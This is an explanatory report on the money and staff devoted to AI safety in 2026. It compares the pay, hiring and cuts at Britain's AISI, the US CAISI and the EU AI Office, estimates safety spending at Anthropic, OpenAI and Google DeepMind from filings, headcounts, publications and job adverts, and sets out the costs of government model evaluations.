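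The top of AISI's pay scale is almost the same as the top of the ordinary American scale. But NIST has budgeted less than that for CAISI's 34 new posts, with no salary above $169,279. IFP's own estimate used a midpoint of $195,200 for CAISI's technical staff, and IFP argued that senior researchers and team leaders would need more. NIST could pay them above the ordinary scale under special rules for senior scientific staff, but its 2027 request does not budget for such salaries.

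The EU's salaries are the lowest of the three before tax, but its staff pay little tax, so the gap in take-home pay between Brussels and London is smaller than the gap in the table. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from industry.

### Nationality, clearance and time

The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and it faces political pressure to balance its staff by nationality across the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that few Europeans have the necessary skills, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer other European cities to Brussels.

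Recruitment to the office also takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Senior posts took longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant about nine months later, when the office also lacked a head for its AI Safety unit. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

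AISI can consider applicants of any nationality, but security clearance can be an obstacle. The programme manager job requires a level of clearance that normally depends on five years' residence in Britain, so a researcher arriving from California may have trouble getting it. AISI sponsors the clearance application, and candidates don't need clearance in advance. They must also pass several interviews and a take-home exercise.

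CAISI requires its staff to be US citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office lets it recruit near the main developers, among people who might refuse a lower-paid job if they also had to move to Washington. However, applicants for one of its research scientist posts had to use the federal government's general jobs site and submit a résumé of no more than two pages. NIST warned that reviewers would ignore anything beyond that, a limit poorly suited to scientists with long publication lists.

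AISI has avoided some of these problems because the government designed it to work outside much of the normal bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compared it to a start-up within government. AISI takes people on secondment and offers early access to unreleased models. DSIT also created an AI sourcing team to bring specialists into government. The evidence doesn't show which of these measures helped most, but together with higher pay they probably explain much of AISI's lead over the EU AI Office. At least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved the other way.

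### Departures and cuts at CAISI

CAISI's main staffing problem in 2026 was turnover. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. ABC News reported that his replacement resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST also became CAISI's acting director. It reported other departures too, but didn't say how many.

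In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration also planned to move three of CAISI's remaining senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If CAISI has about 32 people, three would be nearly a tenth of its staff. They might continue to work on testing, but the centre would have fewer experienced people to run its teams.

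Earlier threats to the staff came from wider job cuts. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described the institute as effectively finished because the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. That October, the Commerce Department laid off hundreds of people, including some at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The budget office counted about 600 layoffs across the department, while a department official said the number was closer to 440. Neither count shows how many worked at CAISI.

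On paper, NIST's AI work as a whole grew from 81 positions in 2025 to 93 in 2026, while positions in the account that funds NIST's laboratories fell from 2,675 to 2,450. But all six of CAISI's teams had stopped hiring by 30 September 2026, according to NIST. That was the last day of the fiscal year and of the period covered by CAISI's two-year loan, so uncertainty about funding may explain the pause.

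## What company accounts and commitments show about safety spending

Anthropic's operations cost about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, but its reported expenses do not list safety separately. OpenAI and Alphabet disclose even less. The most useful figure so far is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during one week in July 2026.

### Anthropic's prospectus

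A company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, with accounts up to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The interim accounts in that amendment are unaudited.

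Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. Its total operating costs were therefore about $16.98 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $8.945 billion (53%) of that, but this includes the cost of serving customers as well as research.

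| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Total operating costs | Compute and infrastructure | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.29 billion | $16.98 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $17.52 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Nine months | $33.24 billion | $34.50 billion | $18.81 billion | $1.26 billion |

The third-quarter compute figure comes from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Anthropic spent more on its operations in those three months than in the previous six, so any estimate of safety spending needs a date. Its compute bill for all of 2023 was $433 million, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

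Some of Anthropic's costs have little to do with building or testing models. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that quarter's costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Some of that may eventually reach outside AI safety groups, but it is not part of Anthropic's own safety work. The net loss is an even less useful measure of spending, because $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable.

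The reported plans for the money from the share sale don't set any aside specifically for safety either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an offering of about 801 million of the company's own shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses. EconoTimes lists infrastructure, operating costs, and hiring or keeping staff among the possible uses, all of which could support safety work or product development.

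Cash is unlikely to limit Anthropic's safety work, because the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Computing power is scarcer. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Chips running a safety experiment can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time.

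### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Anthropic's operating loss for the same year was more than $8 billion (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026).

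Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and also one of its investors. This figure can't be used to measure safety work, because payments for computing cover customer requests, training and safety experiments alike. According to PitchBook (2026), OpenAI filed for its own share offering on 8 June 2026, one week after Anthropic's confidential draft.

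Google DeepMind's spending is harder still to isolate because the lab is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, but that also covers work on search, YouTube, phones and self-driving cars. Its annual reports put the cost of developing general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", along with various corporate costs. DeepMind's British subsidiary, which sells research to the rest of the group, files separate accounts, but these leave out Google DeepMind staff employed by other Alphabet companies.

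### Why safety is hard to find in accounts

Companies buy computing in bulk and decide later how to use it. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, records an agreement to provide Anthropic with capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic could use the same chips to train a model and to test it for deception. To work out how much of the bill went to safety, an accountant would need usage records for each job and a rule for splitting the cost of jobs with more than one purpose.

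Staff costs are also hard to divide between safety and other work. An engineer may build a simulated company network to test a model's hacking skill, but colleagues can then use it to train a model to program better. The engineer's salary covers both uses. Unless staff record their hours by purpose, a manager has to guess the split or assign the whole salary to the engineer's team.

Some work, such as training from human feedback, would have no obvious category even with perfect records. Research on what happens inside a model can reveal hidden goals, but it can also show engineers why the model performs badly. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed a way to classify computing so that governments or companies could limit its use for making AI more capable. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify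 each activity by whether it actually improves capabilities.

One method for separating safety research from capabilities research, designed for a limit on computing, counts doubtful work as capabilities because a company under such a limit would have a reason to relabel its research as safety. It also treats work that needs little computing as negligible. Both choices make sense for that purpose, but they would understate safety spending. Reading transcripts and designing biology tests take a lot of expensive staff time and few chips, so this method would miss much of what an evaluation team costs.

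A company that wanted to appear responsible could count as safety spending everything with some safety benefit, including security and much of its ordinary model training. Its reported total might be several times higher without any change in the work.

American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose, so it need not disclose what it spends on safety. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, a newer rule will require listed companies to break down their expenses further by type of cost, such as employee pay and depreciation. Anthropic could comply fully without separating an alignment researcher's pay from that of someone who trains coding models.

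Beyond the items they must report, companies disclose what they judge to be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the company initially makes this judgement itself, and that the people who draft a prospectus choose which costs to name and which to include in a total. Safety spending could be large enough to matter to the public but still have little effect on the share price.

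Companies may also have reason to play down safety spending in a prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business. That is one commentator's interpretation, but the incentive is plausible, since investors would see safety spending as a cost unless it protects future sales.

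As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty to the public does not set an amount to spend. The company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* tracks its progress, and the first goal listed is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. The report measures success against the company's charter, and a company could meet or miss such a goal at many levels of spending.

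### Anthropic's figure for safety computing

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measures of its internal work, including how it divides its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety accounted for about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI accounted for about 12%.

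The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing only, which excludes the computing used to serve customers. Safety's share of all the company's computing would be 3% if research used half of the total, and 2% if it used a third. The week may also have been unusual. For example, a large training run would lower the safety share even if the safety teams used as much computing as before.

Anthropic warned against treating safety's 6% share of research chips as a measure of total effort. Safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so safety could have well over 6% of the research staff.

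Nobody outside the company can yet check the number the way an auditor checks revenue. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, with independent auditors verifying the reports. The auditors would check that the computing they can see is used as claimed and that the company has no other computing hidden from them. Lifland wants this mainly as a way to slow AI development, but regular audited figures would also make it possible to compare safety computing over time, though they would not cover salaries.

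### Promises of money, computing and access

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023, when it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people and committed 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

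Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to computing it had secured by mid-2023. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed amount that starts at 20% of the total falls to about 7% after one year and 2% after two. A lasting commitment would have to be a share of each year's computing. OpenAI also never published usage figures that would have let outsiders see whether the team was getting its share.

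Grants to outside researchers are easier to verify because someone else receives the money, but the sums are small. OpenAI announced $10 million in alignment grants in December 2023, with support from Eric Schmidt. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund AISI created for independent researchers. General AI research grants, such as the $10 million Anthropic committed to research in Canada, count as safety spending only to the extent that recipients use them for safety. Anthropic's compute bill averaged about $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so $10 million would have paid for a little over two hours of compute.

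The largest pledge, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, is much vaguer. The foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that the money would go to health and what it called AI resilience, but did not divide it between the two or set a deadline. Resilience can include helping society cope with AI, for instance through better cyber defence, which is valuable but does not make OpenAI's own models safer.

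Companies also give computing as credits for using their models, and these credits can cost the companies less than their face value. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million of credits to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, presumably valued at the prices customers pay. According to Sacra, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. At that ratio, £200 million of credits would correspond to about £116 million of computing. The cost of serving the laboratory would probably be lower, since Anthropic's expense also includes training and research.

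Other commitments do not specify a sum of money. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the computing share. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will do this on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic would mostly give up staff time and some secrecy. For a tester with a small budget, seeing internal records could be worth more than a grant, because the tester cannot buy that access elsewhere.

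A safety policy can also commit a company to costs that depend on what its models do. In its November amendment, Anthropic warns investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress, a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo explains that meeting the threshold could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic would then have to pay for whatever those rules required, and might lose sales if they delayed a model. Its accounts might not list either cost under safety.

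### What 1%, 3% or 10% would come to

The calculation below shows how much Anthropic would have spent on safety in the first half of 2026 at three possible shares of its research and development spending. It assumes that this spending was $10 billion, which would be 59% of the company's total operating costs. The $10 billion and the three shares are round numbers chosen for illustration, so the results are not estimates of actual safety spending.

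The last column shows the most people each sum could employ for six months if none of it were spent on computing. It assumes $600,000 per person, because Anthropic's employees cost more than $100,000 each per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That average probably includes pay in shares.

| Safety share of an assumed $10 billion | Sum for six months | Most staff it could pay for |
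|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | About 170 |
| 3% | $300 million | About 500 |
| 10% | $1 billion | About 1,670 |

Even the lowest sum in the table, which covers half a year, is more than AISI's planned budget of about $80 million for all of 2026-27. But the comparison is loose because the table does not list which activities count as safety. The cost of an evaluation team alone might fall in the first row, while a total that included alignment research and safeguards could fall in the second or third.

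Anthropic's 6% figure gives a rough check on these rows. Costs other than compute and infrastructure came to about $8 billion in the first half, so computing would have made up at least $2 billion of a $10 billion research expense, and at most the full $8.945 billion. If safety used 6% of that computing throughout the half-year, its share would have cost between about $120 million and $537 million, or 1.2% to 5.4% of the assumed research expense, excluding staff costs. This assumes that the week in July was typical and that a chip-hour for safety cost the same as any other.

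On those assumptions, the 1% row is too low for safety as Anthropic defines it, because computing alone would use up the money. The 10% row is harder to rule out. Even if safety computing cost the maximum of $537 million, Anthropic would have to spend another $463 million on people and other costs, enough to employ about 770 staff for six months. Whether that is realistic depends on how many people at Anthropic work on safety.

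## Outside counts of developers' safety staff

Outside counts of the combined safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind range from 85 to about 370. The counts differ mostly because they include different jobs. None separates the people who evaluate models from other safety staff, so the sizes of the evaluation teams remain unknown.

### The Bloomberg count

In her March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. The four companies employed more than 11,000 people, so safety staff made up at most 3.4% of their workforce.

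Olson called this a rough estimate. Mentat points out that the count leaves "safety" undefined, although alignment researchers, moderators, policy staff and red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses) do very different jobs. Without a definition, anyone who repeats the count next year can't tell whether a change came from hiring or from counting different roles.

The number of safety staff also varies widely around the average. Mentat gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures match the ones in Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. A month earlier, in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, Olson had put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 2,000. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would be about 8.5% of its staff.

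The total of 11,000 combines workforces that are hard to compare. According to Epoch AI's *AI companies* database, many OpenAI employees are in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Google DeepMind could therefore appear to have a larger share of safety staff than OpenAI even if both had the same number of safety staff for every employee who develops models. The share can also change quickly. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026, which would almost halve its safety share if its safety teams stayed the same size.

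The figure for OpenAI has some support from inside the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). The two figures may not be independent, since both could come from OpenAI.

Kolter also listed a safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations, and a preparedness team, which deals with the company's Preparedness Framework. His list included an alignment team, a model policy team that writes the company's specification of how its models should behave, and other teams that focus on investigations. These teams roughly match the middle sense of safety spending, with some trust work added.

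### A count of full-time safety researchers

Six months before Olson, McAleese (2025) arrived at much lower numbers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a study of the growth of AI safety research worldwide. McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents did technical work in the field, including 85 at the three leading developers.

| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Olson, March 2026, as Mentat reports it |
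|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Anthropic | 40 | About 170 together with Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | About 170 together with Anthropic |
| Meta | 5 | Not counted |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |

McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what he called an intuitive guess. When a reader said the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were surprisingly small, he explained that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He acknowledged that many other employees might sometimes work on safety and that he could be underestimating both companies.

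This rule leaves out most people who run safeguards on a live product, because they write few papers. It also leaves out researchers who split their time. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the analysis, McAleese gave the example of someone who tests language models on ordinary benchmarks and also develops new alignment methods. That person would not be counted, although half of their work might be on safety.

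McAleese probably missed some people who met his rule. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 members, compared with his estimate of 30. Another noticed he had raised his estimates for past years since an earlier version, and suggested the current figures might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. McAleese replied that much of the increase came from adding organisations and from a simpler assumption about how they grew, which weakens the second reader's argument.

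AISI is a better check because its official numbers are known. McAleese put its technical staff at 50 in September 2025, when the institute reported about 90. If he undercounted the companies by the same proportion, the true figures under his rule would be about 72 for Anthropic, 54 for Google DeepMind and 27 for OpenAI. However, one organisation is a weak basis for a correction, and AISI's technical count may include people who do no research.

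Growth and undercounting can explain only part of the gap between McAleese's count and Olson's. McAleese estimated that the field grows by 21% a year, which would turn his 85 people into about 94 by March 2026. Doubling that to allow for people he missed gives 188, about half of Olson's 370 for the same companies. The rest of the gap probably comes from counting different jobs. OpenAI alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, which fits this explanation because Kolter's list includes guardrails, model policy and investigations, and McAleese's rule would mostly exclude those jobs.

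The choice of counting rule can reverse the comparison with government. In McAleese's table, AISI has more technical safety staff than any developer. But the 200 people Kolter described are about twice AISI's technical staff. Comparing AISI's official figure of over 100 with McAleese's 40 for Anthropic would be misleading, because he gave AISI only 50.

### What the counts imply about Anthropic's spending

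These counts make it unlikely that 10% of Anthropic's research spending went to safety in the first half of 2026. After computing costs, that share would have paid for at least about 770 safety staff, but Olson found fewer than half that many at four companies.

If Anthropic had 40 to 170 safety staff, and each cost $600,000 for six months, it would have spent $24 million to $102 million on them. Adding the earlier estimate of $120 million to $537 million for computing gives a total of $144 million to $639 million, or 1.4% to 6.4% of the assumed research expense of $10 billion. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about computing, so a more accurate staff count would narrow it only a little.

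### Publications

Outsiders can also look at what the companies publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind papers only to 2023.

Finke gave a Gemini model the title of each publication, but not its text, and the model assigned probabilities to three labels: safety, capabilities and other. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, so a paper with a 55% probability of being about safety counted the same as one with 99%.

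For each company, Finke then fitted a spline, a curve of joined segments that can change direction but cannot jump, to show how the chance that a publication concerned safety changed over time. Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over the period, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke gives no single percentage for each company, and the curves' 90% confidence bands overlap or nearly do.

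The bands are wide because there are few publications. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year. If three of a year's six posts were about safety, the 90% interval for the underlying share would run from 15% to 85%. Fitting a curve through all the years narrows this interval somewhat, but the ranking of the companies is still uncertain.

Anthropic's decline may partly reflect where it publishes. Finke collected posts from the company's main research page, but a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its alignment work on a separate blog, and listed more than a dozen missing posts. For example, if half of the 86 posts Finke collected were about safety, adding 15 missing safety posts would raise the share from 50% to 57%. Finke also suggested that the share could have fallen because product teams published more while the safety work stayed the same.

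Even a complete list of publications would be a poor measure of labour. Companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret but can publish safety work with less harm to their business, so safety's share of publications is probably higher than its share of research staff. Google DeepMind's many papers on science unrelated to its Gemini models have the opposite effect, lowering safety's share of its publications. A short blog post by two people also counts as much as a paper that took 30 people a year.

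Evaluation work is especially hard to detect this way. Evaluation teams usually report their findings in system cards, which Finke did not collect as a separate group, so a team could test twice as many models without changing the curve.

### Job adverts

Job adverts are more current than publications, but they show the posts a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the companies' open roles in early March 2026, the same month as Olson's count. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%, after rising sharply over the previous year. The paper gives no share for safety.

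Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many research jobs OpenAI was advertising. Its 21 chip-design openings were 3% of the total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. But a single advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet.

Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, did look for safety jobs, using an AI model to sort the adverts. Anthropic had the most safety jobs. OpenAI's alignment team was not hiring publicly, and most of the OpenAI jobs listed under safety were in conventional security. Lindsay counted seven research adverts at OpenAI, whereas Denain and Hutcheson's percentages imply 50. The two analyses cover different dates, but the size of the gap suggests that they also used different definitions of research.

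Lindsay's categories would make it hard to calculate a safety share anyway. One category combined AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability came under research. A company's "safety" figure would therefore rise if it hired network security engineers, but not if it hired people to study deception in models.

Other sources give only hints, drawn from job adverts. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, a 2025 review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports fewer safety-relevant adverts at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, but gives no numbers for either. Finke found the opposite trend in OpenAI's publications. *What frontier AI labs*, an anonymous web page, lists six safety and alignment openings at Google DeepMind, about 9% of the total implied by the page's percentages. Filling two or three of them would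 change that share substantially.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page may offer better data. It includes a daily archive of job adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Epoch updated in late November 2026. Researchers could use the archive to see how long each safety job stayed open and which teams kept hiring. They would still need to know how many people were already on those teams, and the archive does not cover Google DeepMind.

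### What the companies say about their teams

The companies describe their safety teams in some detail but rarely say how many people are on them. According to the OpenAI job advert *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, the Preparedness team, which is part of Safety Systems, measures what models can do, keeps safeguards and security adequate for extreme threats, and coordinates. Because the team does more than evaluation, its size would not show how many evaluators OpenAI has.

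Anthropic has separate teams for alignment science, alignment training and alignment stress-testing. Anthropic (2026) named the leaders of all three in its call for research residency applications, but gave no team sizes. Counting residents would also inflate a headcount, since they stay for six weeks to six months, and six weeks is only about 0.12 of a full-time equivalent.

Anthropic was also recruiting specialists in particular dangers in July 2026, at salaries in the mid-to-high $200,000s, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). That is well above the $195,000 maximum on AISI's pay scale. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly hires such experts to stress-test its systems and strengthen its defences before a model is released. Their jobs therefore combine evaluation with safeguards, much like those on OpenAI's Preparedness team.

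### Safety work outside safety teams, and product work inside them

Developers can fairly object that counting only safety teams misses much of the work. Engineers who train a model also affect whether it refuses dangerous requests, and those who build its tools decide what it can access. Another advert, OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, describes a safety researcher who works closely with the training and capabilities teams. People on those teams presumably spend some of their time on the same problems.

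If the other 10,600 or so employees in Olson's count spent an average of 5% of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of about 530 full-time staff, more than the 373 dedicated staff. That average is probably too high, since many of these employees work in sales or administration. If only a third of the 10,600 spent 5% of their time on safety, they would add about 177. Nobody has published the time records needed to check either figure.

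Sharing responsibility across teams also makes it easier to claim that work is continuing after one of them has closed. Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research of OpenAI's dissolved superalignment and AGI readiness teams. A total of 200 doesn't show how much of that research continued, though he may well be right that some of it did.

The opposite worry is that some safety staff mostly serve the product. Lindsay describes Anthropic's Safeguards team as building safety into the product, and expects research on how models work to help the company sell to banks and hospitals, whose regulators want explanations. The same team might work on preventing a model from helping to make a nerve agent and on keeping a customer's chatbot from embarrassing the customer. Both jobs are useful, but only the first reduces the dangers that AISI and CAISI test for.

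As a company gains customers, it will need more people to handle abuse, so its safety headcount can grow while the number of people studying dangerous capabilities stays the same. A rise in OpenAI's figure from 200 to 300 would therefore be weak evidence that it was testing its models more thoroughly.

### Evaluation staff at each company

The published evidence supports only rough upper limits on the number of dedicated evaluation staff at these companies in early 2026. OpenAI had fewer than 200, a total that also includes staff working on alignment, model policy and investigations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had fewer than about 170, if Olson's count uses Mentat's figures for OpenAI and xAI. xAI had at most two or three.

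There is no similar basis for lower limits. McAleese put only AISI and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, in his category for evaluations. He gave each developer a single label for all its safety researchers, such as "interpretability" for Anthropic, so his table does not show how many of them tested models. Evaluators could have been a quarter of OpenAI's 200 safety researchers (50) or half (100), and no published figure shows which is closer.

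## What a given depth of testing costs

IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its duties, and $26 million for a minimal version. About three-quarters of the larger sum would go to staff and only 7% to computing. Costs measured in 2025 and 2026 suggest both figures could be too low, because tests of advanced models go out of date within months and long tests use a lot of computing.

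### How the estimate works

IFP talked to people at leading evaluation organisations, then estimated how many people would be needed for each task in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in the commerce secretary's announcement of CAISI. The report appeared on 13 May 2026, according to IFP's *Emerging Technology* page.

The $26 million centre would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, and write some basic standards. It would have little time to work with industry or other governments. The $84 million centre would run more kinds of tests more often. It would also work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI and help set up a system for banks and utilities to report attacks that use AI.

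The calculation has only a few steps. IFP assumes that each employee costs $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by about 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. It adds 10% to the staff bill for further overhead. It then takes that larger sum and adds another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The total is therefore:

staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

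Each employee adds about $454,000 to the budget, so $84 million pays for about 185 people and $26 million for about 57. The table divides up the $84 million budget. The table's last column is each staff cost divided by $350,000, and the leadership and support row is what remains after the other items.

| Part of the $84 million budget | Cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
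| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Overhead | $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | – |
| Computing | $5.7 million | – |

IFP's estimate includes 36 leadership and support staff, more than its own rule of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff would give. Under that rule, the 149 people in the four main areas of work would need only 15 to 25 support staff, and the whole centre would cost $74 million to $79 million. IFP may have added some senior posts separately. It also describes the $84 million as "at least" in one place and "up to" in another, so it is unclear whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum.

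NIST's request for 34 new posts at CAISI works out at about $470,000 per post, within 4% of the $454,000 per person in IFP's model. The two figures aren't fully independent, because IFP took its multiplier of 1.8 from an earlier NIST budget. That multiplier may already cover some of the 10% overhead that IFP adds afterwards. Without that 10%, the larger centre would cost about $76 million.

Higher salaries would raise the total. IFP uses the same salary for everyone, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. If 50 of the 185 people earned $100,000 more, the total would rise by nearly $12 million a year under the same rules.

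The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities, a large cost that IFP leaves out. The centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, or $31 million to $55 million a year over five years. IFP's estimate is within the range for running costs, but a centre that had to guard stolen or unreleased model weights on its own machines could cost twice as much.

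### Tests that go out of date

The largest item in the $84 million budget is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. IFP expects the finished tests to "run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the 70 people who built them for other work, such as running them. If all 70 moved to monitoring AI and running tests, the number of people doing that work would rise from 39 to 109. If the tests needed constant replacement, it would stay at 39, and the government would get much less testing for the same budget.

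The independent evaluator METR has had to replace its tests much sooner than that. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It published its first results in March 2025, using tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It later enlarged the set, but on 8 May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Even with the enlargement, the tests had been adequate for the best models for only 14 months.

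The models had solved most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, succeeded at more than 80% of them. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. These figures come from a METR researcher's personal post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). The model failed so few tasks that METR had little evidence about where its ability stopped.

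METR then added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. Using the new set, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models were still improving quickly and getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, they grow eightfold in a year, so tasks eight times too long for today's models would be about right for next year's.

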